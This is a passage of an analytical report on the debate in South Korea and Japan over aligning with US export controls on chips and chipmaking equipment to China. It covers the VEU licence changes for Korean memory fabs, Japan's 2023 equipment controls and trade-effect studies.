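# Should South Korea and Japan Align with US Chip Controls on China? The Debate Among Korean and Japanese Analysts

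## What the US controls require, and what South Korea and Japan have at stake

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Japanese and Dutch firms make many of the machines that a chip factory (a "fab") needs, and South Korean firms make most of the world's memory chips, a good part of them in China. Washington has therefore pressed its allies to adopt similar rules. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would add to that pressure.

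Analysts and newspapers in Seoul and Tokyo disagree about how closely their governments should follow US chip controls on China. Full alignment would mean writing controls equal to the American ones into their own laws, covering chips, chipmaking equipment and the servicing of that equipment. Hedging means keeping the US alliance while avoiding commitments that would close off trade with China. Both camps appeal to economic security, meaning the use of trade, investment and technology policy to protect a country from coercion and supply disruption. They disagree about whether Washington or Beijing is more likely to coerce their country.

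### What the rules restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. The bureau argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design weapons and monitor its own citizens.

Sellers need a licence to ship China an AI chip above a performance threshold, or a computer that contains one, and the Bureau refuses by default. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, got under the first threshold by slowing the link between its processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and offered the altered versions to Chinese customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by also counting a chip's total processing performance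 and its performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. The change brought almost every existing AI chip for data centres under control, as the South Korean institute KIEP noted in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023). KIEP also expected the change to reduce demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors and that South Korean firms dominate.

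Chipmaking equipment falls under two kinds of control. Certain advanced machines are on a list, and any shipment of them to China needs a licence. There is also a control on the destination: any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a licence if the supplier knows that it is going to a fab in China that makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

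- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The Bureau applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned fabs above these thresholds but decides case by case for those owned by multinationals. This distinction has mattered a great deal to South Korea.

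The October 2023 extension added more types of machine to the list. It also widened the licence requirement beyond mainland China to Macau and other destinations under a US arms embargo, to stop buyers from routing orders through a third country.

The rules also cover people. A "US person", which includes American citizens wherever they work, needs a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Support includes shipping a machine, arranging its shipment or servicing it, even if the machine is outside US jurisdiction. The rules could therefore stop a Japanese toolmaker's American engineers from working on a Chinese customer's machines, even if the toolmaker's products contain no American parts. The Bureau revised this part in 2023 to interfere less with Americans employed by companies from closely allied countries.

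Many firms objected that the United States had acted alone. In comments summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they warned that foreign suppliers would fill the gap and that customers would "design out" American products. One pointed out that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab might amount to helping a weapons programme. The Bureau answered that the security concern was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on goods with military uses, and that it was acting in anticipation of an agreement there. The American case for allied alignment follows from this exchange, because the controls cost American companies revenue and deprive China of little if other countries sell what US firms may not.

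### How the rules reach a Korean or Japanese firm

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so Washington can restrict those goods without waiting for an ally to legislate. An item that meets both the rule's production test and its destination test needs a US licence on the same terms as one shipped from the United States.

An item passes the production test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also passes if it is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Most of the rule's reach comes from this second condition, because fabs around the world use some American machines. All high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal summary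 published by Cambridge University Press.

The destination test varies between versions of the rule. In 2020 the Bureau used the rule against one company, the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. In October 2022 it wrote versions for AI chips going to China, for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that face extra licence requirements. One of the 28 is Sugon, which builds supercomputers. If a Japanese firm sells Sugon a component that passes the production test, it needs a US licence, even though neither company is American and the goods never enter the United States.

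The extension to chipmaking equipment in general came later, in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. To see what difference this made, suppose a South Korean toolmaker builds a deposition machine at home and sells it to SK hynix, one of the country's two big memory makers, for its DRAM fab in Wuxi, China. The machine contains a control chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools.

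1. The toolmaker first has to find out whether US law covers the machine. Under the 2022 rules it probably did not, unless American parts made up more than a permitted share of the machine's value. Under the version of December 2024 the control chip can be enough. If the machine is of a listed type, the rule applies even where it merely contains a part from a plant built on US technology, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) pointed out.
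2. The destination comes next. A listed machine needs a licence for any fab in China. An unlisted item that is under US jurisdiction for some other reason needs one if the Wuxi fab makes DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer.
3. The Bureau then reviews the application. Since the owner of the fab is South Korean, it weighs the level of technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans. The same machine ordered by an advanced Chinese-owned fab would face a presumption of denial. Until the end of 2025 SK hynix could avoid individual applications, because its fabs held a standing authorisation known as Validated End User status, which Washington has since replaced with annual licences.

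How the US controls apply can also depend on where the toolmaker is. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that the December 2024 package offered exemptions and incentives to some countries. A firm in an exempt country deals mainly with its own government's rules, which gives an allied government a practical reason to adopt its own controls.

### Memory made in China, machines sold to China

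South Korea depends unusually heavily on chips, which made up 24.4% of its exports in 2025, worth $173.4 billion, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study by AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. About two-thirds of South Korea's chip exports are memory. China, including Hong Kong, has taken around 60% of them over the past decade. That figure overstates the dependence on Chinese customers because China is also an assembly hub, and a memory chip shipped there may leave again inside a phone or a server.

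The fabs are a more direct exposure. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix own large plants in three Chinese cities, and AMRO gives these ranges in its report of March 2026:

| Fab | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's total output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 30–40% |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | 35–40% |
| Dalian | SK hynix | NAND | 35–37% |

The ranges come from industry reports and measure output, not profit. Even at the low end, neither firm could replace this capacity quickly. AMRO puts the cost of a modern fab at $15–25 billion. Memory makers also have to keep installing new equipment to stay competitive, so a fab loses value, even while it is running, if its owner cannot import new machines.

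Early evidence suggested that foreign ownership gave chip plants in China limited protection from the controls. KIEP found that equipment imports fell severely after the 2022 rules, both in Chinese regions dominated by domestic firms and in those dominated by multinationals, including Shaanxi (home to Xi'an), Jiangsu (Wuxi) and Liaoning (Dalian). A slump in the memory market could explain part of the fall, and KIEP's regional comparison does not by itself separate that effect from the effect of the controls. Exports by South Korea's toolmakers, a smaller industry than its memory makers, fell in every region of China.

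Unlike South Korea, Japan mostly has sales at stake in China. Akabane (2026) recounts in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* that Japan's manufacturing of logic chips stalled at the 40-nanometre level, technology from around 2010, but its makers of equipment and materials stayed competitive. The governing Liberal Democratic Party has built a doctrine on such strengths. It calls for "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep essential economic functions going under outside pressure, and "strategic indispensability", making things that other countries cannot do without. Chipmaking equipment is a standard example of the latter.

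Those sales rose at first. Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, earned 43% of its revenue in China in the quarter before December 2023, up from 24% a year earlier, because Chinese fabs were buying older types of machine that the controls did not cover. The share has since fallen. It was 42% in the year to March 2025, and the company's finance chief expected about 35% for the year to March 2026, according to a December 2025 report by TrendForce, a market research firm, which cited Nikkei. China accounted for 38.6% of sales in April–June 2025, according to *Tokyo Electron Q1 FY2026 slides*, a summary on Investing.com.

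Japan's top five chip toolmakers are Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen Holdings, Disco and Kokusai Electric. Their combined sales to China fell 12% to ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to Nikkei figures in TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Sales to China fell nearly 20% at the three firms that make machines for forming circuits on the wafer, while demand for testing and packaging tools held up.

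Export controls are not the only cause of the decline. China now requires chipmakers to buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and Chinese toolmakers are taking market share from American and European firms as well as Japanese ones. The decline has not hurt Tokyo Electron's earnings much. In October 2026 the company forecast an 87% rise in operating profit, to ¥1.17 trillion, on demand from the AI boom, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). China is still a very large customer, but Japanese toolmakers could withstand the loss of orders there better than they could in 2023.

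The two countries would therefore lose different things by aligning. A Japanese toolmaker that gives up a Chinese order loses revenue, some of which it may recover elsewhere. A South Korean memory maker that cannot bring machines into Xi'an or Wuxi loses the use of factories it has already built there.

### What the debate turns on, and who takes part

Four considerations recur in both countries. First, firms would lose revenue from China, some of which funds their research. Second, both countries rely on American forces for their defence, so they cannot easily refuse Washington on something it regards as a matter of national security. Third, some favour hedging because they doubt that American policy will stay consistent or fear Chinese retaliation. Fourth, Chinese firms may take the sales that allies give up and use the income to catch up.

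Some of these worries have precedents. China suspended exports of rare earths after a collision near the disputed Senkaku Islands in 2010, which taught Tokyo that trade could be used as diplomatic leverage. American pressure has also hurt Japan. Under a 1986 agreement with Washington, Japanese chipmakers accepted constraints on their prices, which Akabane says benefited South Korean rivals who were exempt. But he also blames Japanese firms for being slow to invest and adapt, which makes the episode weaker evidence against deferring to Washington.

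Two of the main South Korean voices in the debate are government-funded institutes. The Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP) studies trade and foreign economic relations, and the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET) works on industrial policy. The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a private think tank in Seoul, concentrates on foreign policy and security. In Tokyo, the Institute of Geoeconomics, a think tank within the private foundation International House of Japan, studies where economics and security overlap. The Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) is attached to the ministry that administers Japan's export controls. South Korean newspapers range from the conservative Chosun Ilbo and JoongAng Ilbo to the progressive Hankyoreh. Japanese newspapers range from the conservative Yomiuri to the liberal Asahi, and Nikkei is the closest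 to business.

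## South Korea: the dispute over its memory factories in China

Since October 2022, Samsung and SK hynix have needed US permission to bring American machines into their memory plants in China, and the US government has changed the terms twice. This record is the most direct evidence in the alignment debate of what South Korea gets for cooperating.

### From a waiver to annual licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security softened its October 2022 rules with a temporary waiver for Samsung and SK hynix (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS says VEU program is loophole*, 2025). A year later it gave both companies a broad and more durable form of Validated End User (VEU) status, which exempts a set list of goods from individual licences. The VEU programme dates from 2007, and SK hynix's plant in Wuxi had been listed since 2010 and Samsung's in Xi'an since 2013.

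In October 2023, the rule in the Federal Register (2023) expanded the list of permitted goods to everything under US jurisdiction needed to make DRAM at Wuxi and NAND at Xi'an. The one exception was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment, the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, along with parts and software designed for it. In return, the companies accepted four conditions: civilian uses only, advance US approval of their customers, plans for protecting technology, and regular reporting.

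Even the most generous American terms excluded EUV machines, and this mattered most for DRAM. KIEP pointed out in December 2023 that fabs in China would struggle to make the more advanced generations of DRAM without these machines, and urged South Korea to develop substitutes for them. The terms therefore limited how advanced the DRAM made at Wuxi could be.

In 2023 the US government described the arrangement as a product of its alliance with South Korea. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) credited close consultation between the two governments, and Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called VEU status "an important tool for ensuring continued partnership".

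On 29 August 2025 the same Bureau, under a new administration, called this privilege a "Biden-era loophole". BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argues that it was unfair to American companies because no US-owned fab in China had it. The Bureau said that it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but that it did not intend to grant licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Neither the announcement nor the rule that followed mentions South Korea.

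That rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. It also removed SK hynix's Dalian plant from the list of validated end users, where it still appeared under the name of its former owner, Intel. The Bureau expected the rule to add 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, or about half an hour per application. This estimate leaves out the wait for a decision and the chance of a refusal, which matter far more to a factory with machines on order. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of selfishly turning export controls into a tool.

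Washington then compromised by giving Samsung and SK hynix annual licences at the end of December covering 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC received one for its plant in Nanjing, and said in a statement quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) that suppliers would not need individual licences. An annual licence thus saves much of the paperwork that VEU status saved. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that, unlike VEU status, it covers only certain equipment, limits quantities, excludes upgrades and expansion, and expires. In early November 2026 SK hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

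The plants can keep running on these terms but cannot keep up with newer ones elsewhere. AMRO calls the result a segmentation of production, in which South Korean firms keep mature technology in China and have to put advanced manufacturing outside it.

### Dalian and the New York plants

SK hynix soon ran into the ban on expansion. Its Dalian plant makes NAND for its American subsidiary Solidigm, which sells storage drives for data centres. In 2026 SK hynix wanted to resume investment in a second plant on the site and asked for licences to equip it. The company argued that this was not an expansion, since the machines would go into an existing, empty cleanroom (the sealed hall where chips are made).

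The argument had a partial precedent in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States and limits how far recipients may expand in China. In the detailed rules, Washington agreed to measure expansion by cleanroom space and not count equipment, as TSMC and the US industry association had asked. Kim Hyok-jung, a KIEP researcher, gives this example in a 2023 talk on American chip policy, *美 반도체 장악 야욕, 국제안보가 흔들린다*. But the subsidy rules do not bind the officials who grant export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told SK hynix in late October 2026 that he did not want more American equipment going into China for upgrades or expansion, according to Nam. Washington left the request pending and never formally refused it.

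Solidigm was planning to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, upstate New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. SK hynix wanted extra output from Dalian to help pay for them, and Solidigm had made the American project conditional on the China licences. Wang (2026) noted in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that a year-end deadline for a US tax incentive added to the pressure. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York project, and the state governor's office confirmed it. The licences had still not been granted. The governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

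The export-control licences were not the only obstacle to the American factory. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders. In October SK hynix had suspended a plan to list Solidigm on a US stock exchange, which would have been another source of money. One of the people who described the decision to Reuters cited the NAND slowdown as a reason for it. A company facing a glut had reason to reconsider $45 billion of new capacity even if it had the licences. Solidigm says it is still looking at sites around the world and has not made a decision.

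### What the controls have cost

KIEP and KIET have both tried to measure the damage to trade. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024) estimates that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5%. South Korea's sales dropped, while Dutch sales rose because Dutch firms dominate lithography.

KIEP's earlier work suggests that South Korean toolmakers suffered, even though Seoul had not restricted them, because many of their machines complement American ones. A fab that cannot buy the American machine has less use for the South Korean one that works alongside it. The 32.5% figure measures China's purchases from all suppliers, so it gives little indication of how much South Korea lost.

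The choice of period matters too. In a talk, Kim Hyok-jung compared the first five months of 2022 with the same months of 2023 and found changes ranging from a 71% fall to a 20% rise, depending on the part of China. This comparison includes the shock but not the recovery later in 2023, when the rush for older types of machine lifted Tokyo Electron's sales.

Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, looked at chips instead of machines. Both work at KIET, the industrial policy institute. They used a gravity equation, a standard model of trade that in its basic form predicts flows between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Their data are South Korea's monthly exports from January 2018 to March 2024, divided into very fine product categories. In words, the equation is:

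log of exports (product, country, month) = effect of the 2020 controls + effect of the October 2022 controls + effect of the October 2023 controls + country-product term + country-month term + product-month term + error

Each "effect" applies only to chips on the US control list that went to China or Hong Kong after the date in question. The three terms that follow control for size and distance, among other things. The country-product term controls for China's consistently large purchases of memory, the country-month term for a general weakening of Chinese demand for South Korean goods, and the product-month term for a worldwide fall in the price of a particular chip. The effects therefore measure the change in chip exports to China compared with other exports to China and with exports of the same chips to other countries.

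After October 2022 Kim and Cho found:

| South Korean exports to China | Value | Unit price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | −13.7% | no significant change | about −15% |
| Memory chips | −31.9% | −34.6% | no significant change |

Kim and Cho also report falls of 26% for discrete components (single-function devices) and 43% for parts of such components. These figures appear to be raw coefficients, which come to about 23% and 35% when converted the way Kim and Cho convert the memory result. The October 2023 tightening had no significant further effect on overall exports, though the data cover only a few months after it.

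Memory chip prices collapsed worldwide in 2022 and 2023, as the controls arrived, and Kim and Cho do not discuss this slump. The product-month term in their estimate would remove a fall in prices that was equal for every buyer, but not a slump that hit memory sales to China harder than sales elsewhere. There are reasons to suspect such a slump. About 72% of South Korea's memory exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022, so the other countries in the comparison are a minority of the trade, and they may have been buying different products. If customers elsewhere moved to expensive memory for AI servers in 2023 while Chinese customers kept buying ordinary chips, the unit price of exports to China would fall relative to exports elsewhere even if the controls had no effect.

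The table shows memory prices down by a third and quantities unchanged, which fits that explanation quite well. Kim and Cho say instead that exporters switched to cheaper memory to avoid the controls. But the 2022 rules targeted AI chips, supercomputers and equipment, and Washington did not ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China until December 2024. Exporters therefore had no need to switch for most of the memory South Korea sold there in 2023.

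Other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. Memory exports to China rose by about a third after the 2020 controls on Huawei, so the 2022 fall started from a high level. Together, the two estimates put memory exports only about 9% below their level before September 2020. The control list also covers about 92% of South Korea's chip exports to China, so limiting the analysis to listed chips excludes little. When Kim and Cho counted all chips, the overall decline was larger, which is hard to explain if the controls caused it. Their 32% is best read as the amount by which memory sales to China fell behind sales elsewhere, with the controls as one likely cause among several.

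Neither study puts a price on the larger exposure, the lost value of plants that their owners may not upgrade.

### Working with Washington, and spreading the risk

KIEP's researchers have argued for engaging with the US controls while acknowledging the drawbacks. In 2023 the institute said that the controls slow Chinese competitors in chip design and production, a benefit critics tend to overlook, and that South Korean firms should use the extra time. It also said that if Washington built a multilateral system of controls, joining would hurt South Korea's chip-equipment makers in the Chinese market but give Seoul better information and a say in the rules.

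The institute also advised companies to reduce their exposure. Kim, Oh and Kwon (2023), in *미국의 대중 반도체 수출통제 확대의 경제적 영향과 대응 방안*, a study of the controls' economic effects, recommended that South Korea spread the risks to its chip manufacturing and strengthen the upstream industry, which supplies fabs with what they need to make chips. KIEP's 2024 brief also recommended bringing production home and working with international partners. This advice applies whichever way Seoul leans on alignment, which may be part of its appeal for a government institute. But following it is slow and expensive, because moving production means building new fabs.

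Kim Hyok-jung argued in October 2023 that the United States accepts objections if they are specific and well founded. His main example was the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidises electric cars and batteries. In his view, Washington accepted more of South Korea's requests on that law than of Japan's or the European Union's. He thought an objection was most likely to succeed if it served American security, pointed to a supply chain disruption and made the rules easier to follow. He called the open-ended exemption for the fabs in China very positive, and did not expect American chip policy to differ much between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

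The last of these judgements has held up poorly. Kim was right that controls would keep tightening under either president, since they need no vote in Congress, but the exemption he welcomed lasted little more than two years. The Dalian request also shows the limits of persuasion on his own terms. SK hynix could offer investment in New York and a coherent argument about cleanrooms, but it could not easily claim that more NAND capacity in China would serve American security.

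In the Asia Times opinion article *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026), James Jungbok Lee argues that Washington should adjust. He says the United States is trying both to draw chip factories to its own soil and to keep advanced technology out of China, and that the same South Korean companies bear the burden of both. He notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used the Dalian affair to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee acknowledges that Beijing has an interest in giving this advice, but he thinks the complaint behind it has some basis. He warns that the rift will widen if Washington ignores that complaint.

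That is an argument for better treatment within the alliance, not for hedging. The Dalian case supports hedging less than it might seem to, because SK hynix was asking to import American machines, which the United States can withhold whatever Seoul's policy is. Keeping a distance from Washington would not have put machines in the empty cleanroom. Full alignment might not have either, because the Bureau objected to expanding any fab in China, even one owned by a company from a friendly country.

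### Did cooperation protect South Korean companies?

The security case for alignment depends on a link between chip policy and the American commitment to defend South Korea, but there is little sign of one in the decisions of 2025 and 2026. Washington justified ending VEU status as a matter of fairness to American firms and did not present it as a penalty for disloyalty. TSMC also received an annual licence at the same time as the South Korean companies.

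South Korea was not singled out for punishment in that episode, but its alliance with the United States did not visibly earn it better treatment than Taiwan. Cooperation helped keep the plants open, since the 2023 authorisation came out of talks between Seoul and Washington. That matters a good deal to companies with a third of their output in China. However, the authorisation covered existing production, and Washington could narrow it without Seoul's consent.

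It has not carried over to trade either. In September 2026 the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said that talks on American chip tariffs were based on the understanding that South Korea would not fare worse than its competitors, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026). By early December the US Trade Representative had found South Korea's industrial policies "unreasonable" under Section 301, a law that allows retaliation against unfair trade practices, and had proposed considering extra duties of up to 25%, subject to exemptions and existing trade commitments. Trump separately threatened companies that do not build in the United States with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports both in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* and quotes an industry official who sees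 South Korean chipmakers being "squeezed" between America's two goals. SK hynix had broken ground just that August on a $4 billion plant in Indiana for packaging high-bandwidth memory.

A supporter of alignment can reply that Seoul never fully aligned. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, whereas South Korea relied on consultation, so its experience shows the results of partial cooperation. The reply has some force, but it is weaker on tariffs, where the American complaint concerns factories inside South Korea. The Trade Representative's finding describes the memory industry as too concentrated, with two South Korean companies holding more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of NAND sales. Even before the finding appeared, President Lee Jae Myung was defending state support for the industry against the American case, as Yi (2026) reported in *President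 defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*. Stricter controls on sales to China would not address the complaint about concentration, which is about the same market share that gives Seoul its best bargaining position.

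## Japan: its own 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

Japan went further than South Korea by adding new controls to its own export rules. Since 23 July 2023 companies have needed a licence to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment from Japan. The rules apply to every destination and do not name China, although they resulted from talks with the United States and the Netherlands about China's chip industry.

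Those talks led to a deal in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they still had details to settle, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which administers export controls, published draft rules on 31 March and the final rules on 23 May.

### What Tokyo put under licence

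METI's outline of the rules groups the 23 items by production stage. Eleven are for depositing thin films on wafers, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment, and one for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns in EUV lithography. The lithography items include argon fluoride immersion machines, the generation before EUV. Almost all of these machines come from Japan's Nikon and the Dutch firm ASML. The controls also cover the technology for designing or building the equipment.

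Exporters can use a simplified procedure for sales to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, as Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported. They have to apply case by case for the other 160 or so, including China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said that this was not an embargo and that Japan could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. His remarks appear in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls.

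Nishimura also denied that Japan was following the US rules of October 2022, but the two countries' lists overlap closely. CISTEC estimates that a single Japanese item covers about 95% or more of the deposition equipment that the US had listed. Japan's other ten deposition items did not appear in that US entry, so Japan's list of deposition equipment was longer at first.

Armstrong, Solís and Urata (2025) explain in *Economic security and new industrial policy* that Japan chose not to name China so that it would stay consistent with international rules against discrimination in trade.

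### Where the rules stop short of the American ones

The US and Japanese controls differ mainly outside the equipment list. The table draws on two CSIS publications, *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) and *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which describes the situation in March 2025.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
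| Unlisted equipment for an advanced Chinese fab | Needs a licence | Needs one only for certain military uses or weapons of mass destruction |
| Chinese chip firms | Many on the Entity List, including YMTC | None publicly listed |
| Re-exports from a third country | Need a licence | Outside the law; METI can only ask exporters to report them |
| Citizens working abroad | Need a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs | Free to do so if they live outside Japan |
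| Investment in foreign chip firms | Under a security programme since January 2025 | Reported afterwards, with no security screening |

The first row accounts for much of the trade in older equipment. If a Japanese company sells an etching machine too old to be on the list to a Chinese fab that makes advanced memory, it does not need a licence under Japanese law unless the sale falls under the military rules. An American company would need one because of the buyer. Less advanced fabs can buy such machines under either country's rules.

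Servicing is another gap, since machines already in China need spare parts and repairs. The online magazine Domino Theory described reports that the Biden administration wanted Japan to limit this work, as the Netherlands had agreed to do. It said Washington might also ask for limits on photoresists, the light-sensitive lithography chemicals whose supply Japanese firms dominate.

METI could add the 23 items by revising a ministerial ordinance, but restricting Japanese citizens abroad or screening outward investment would require the Diet, Japan's parliament, to change the law. In its 2025 study, CSIS argues that allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act matter in addition to these legal limits.

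Japan has since lengthened its list. In January 2025 the government proposed tighter controls on chip testing equipment, design software, materials and some chips, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). METI brought additions into force on 28 May 2025, again to prevent military use and without singling out a country. In testimony to Congress that November, McGuire (2025) said that significant gaps remained between US and allied controls. He recommended suspending allies' exemptions from American extraterritorial rules until their own controls fully matched US controls, an approach close to that of the MATCH Act.

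### Did the controls reduce sales to China?

Neither the Japanese nor the US government publishes how much trade its licensing stops. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi therefore used customs data on Japan's monthly exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023 to estimate the effect of the 2023 rules. They compared chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that the new rules did not cover. At the same time, they compared exports to China and the other countries for which individual licences are required with exports to the 42 countries for which they are not.

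Like Kim and Cho's, their model controls for shifts in demand by country and by product. It also includes a separate term for the US rules of October 2022. It measures how chip equipment sales to China changed, relative to both comparisons, after Japan announced its rules and after it enforced them.

Sales to China rose on both occasions. Hayakawa and colleagues note that Japan records all chipmaking equipment under one customs code, worth $19 billion in exports in 2022, so the statistics don't separate controlled machines from uncontrolled ones. They say this pushes the estimates towards zero. It cannot by itself turn a fall into a rise, however, so something else must have lifted sales, most likely the Chinese rush to buy older machines. Sales to China also look stronger than they were because exports to Taiwan, which is in the comparison group, fell after March 2023.

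The data cover only five months of enforcement. They suggest that the rules did not noticeably reduce Japan's total equipment sales to China in 2023, but they cannot show whether China stopped receiving the most advanced machines.

Armstrong and colleagues also find mixed trade effects, but of American rules rather than Japan's. They extended Hayakawa's *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, which applied a gravity model to monthly world trade up to September 2023. With data to March 2024, they looked at how Japanese and Dutch equipment exports to China responded to two American decisions. When Washington put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, Dutch exports fell significantly and Japanese exports did not. After the second decision, in October 2022, neither country's exports changed significantly.

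They say this is because Japanese machines depend less on American technology, so fewer fell under US law. If that is right, Tokyo had bargaining power in early 2023, because Washington could not easily stop Japanese sales without Tokyo's help. That advantage shrank in December 2024, when Washington widened the foreign direct product rule.

Trade figures may also miss the damage. A VoxEU column published by RIETI suggests that Japanese firms could instead leave China because they can no longer get advanced components there.

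### Why Tokyo accepted American demands

The best-known Japanese account comes from Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who directs the Institute of Geoeconomics and advises METI. In late January 2023, as news of the deal came out, he wrote in the institute's *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant* that Washington had pressed Japan and the Netherlands to choose between their economic interests and American strategic aims. He described this as a test of loyalty, meant to show how firmly allies would stand with the United States against a rising China.

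He was more relaxed about the choice in an interview with Schneider in *Japan's Economic Security Renaissance*, published on 10 April 2024. He said American pressure had been "a good excuse" for the government to accept limits on equipment for high-end chips, but added that Japan was "hiding behind the United States too much" when it confronted China.

Suzuki said that fear of retaliation was "not a major theory in Japan". In his view, Beijing uses economic coercion whenever it suits its policy, provoked or not, so holding back on export controls would do little to protect Japan. He said this made it easier to persuade shareholders to accept controls on sales to a profitable market. Companies can also justify a lost sale to investors more easily when a government rule forbids it than when they give it up voluntarily.

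Suzuki is a government adviser, and he offered no survey or company evidence for this judgement. When Schneider said that Tokyo Electron and others had resisted restrictions that could cost them billions of dollars, Suzuki did not say how that resistance was overcome. The trade results suggest a less flattering explanation, that the industry could accept the rules because they cost it little at first.

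Suzuki wanted the controls to cover as little as possible rather than align fully with Washington's, and he called broad sanctions on China "unthinkable". He was also not convinced that the agreement between Japan, the United States and the Netherlands would work as a lasting system. He said Japan had never before restricted goods that were not on an international regime's list, but that the Wassenaar Arrangement could no longer decide anything with Russia as a member. He proposed a group of 10 to 15 countries instead. This would give Japan a say in the rules, whereas full alignment could leave it copying Washington's decisions.

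One of his worries was that China would come to dominate the market for older types of chip and ruin producers elsewhere, including Japan's Renesas. Yet Japan's narrow controls leave out older machines that help China build the capacity to make those chips.

Shiro Armstrong, an economist at the Australian National University and RIETI, stresses a different motive, fear of American punishment. In *Economic Security in Japan* (2024), he argues that by 2022 Tokyo had set up the system it needed to protect its companies from US sanctions for doing business with China. He traces this concern to 1987, when Toshiba faced heavy penalties for sales to the Soviet bloc that breached Western export controls. He also counts the United States among the countries that use trade as a weapon, because it forced Tokyo into a trade agreement in 2019 by threatening tariffs on Japanese cars.

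Japan, like South Korea, has reason to doubt that the United States rewards cooperation. In 2020 Japan tightened its screening of foreign investment, partly to match its partners' systems. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it still did not get the exempt status the United States gives some allies when screening their investments.

### Has China retaliated?

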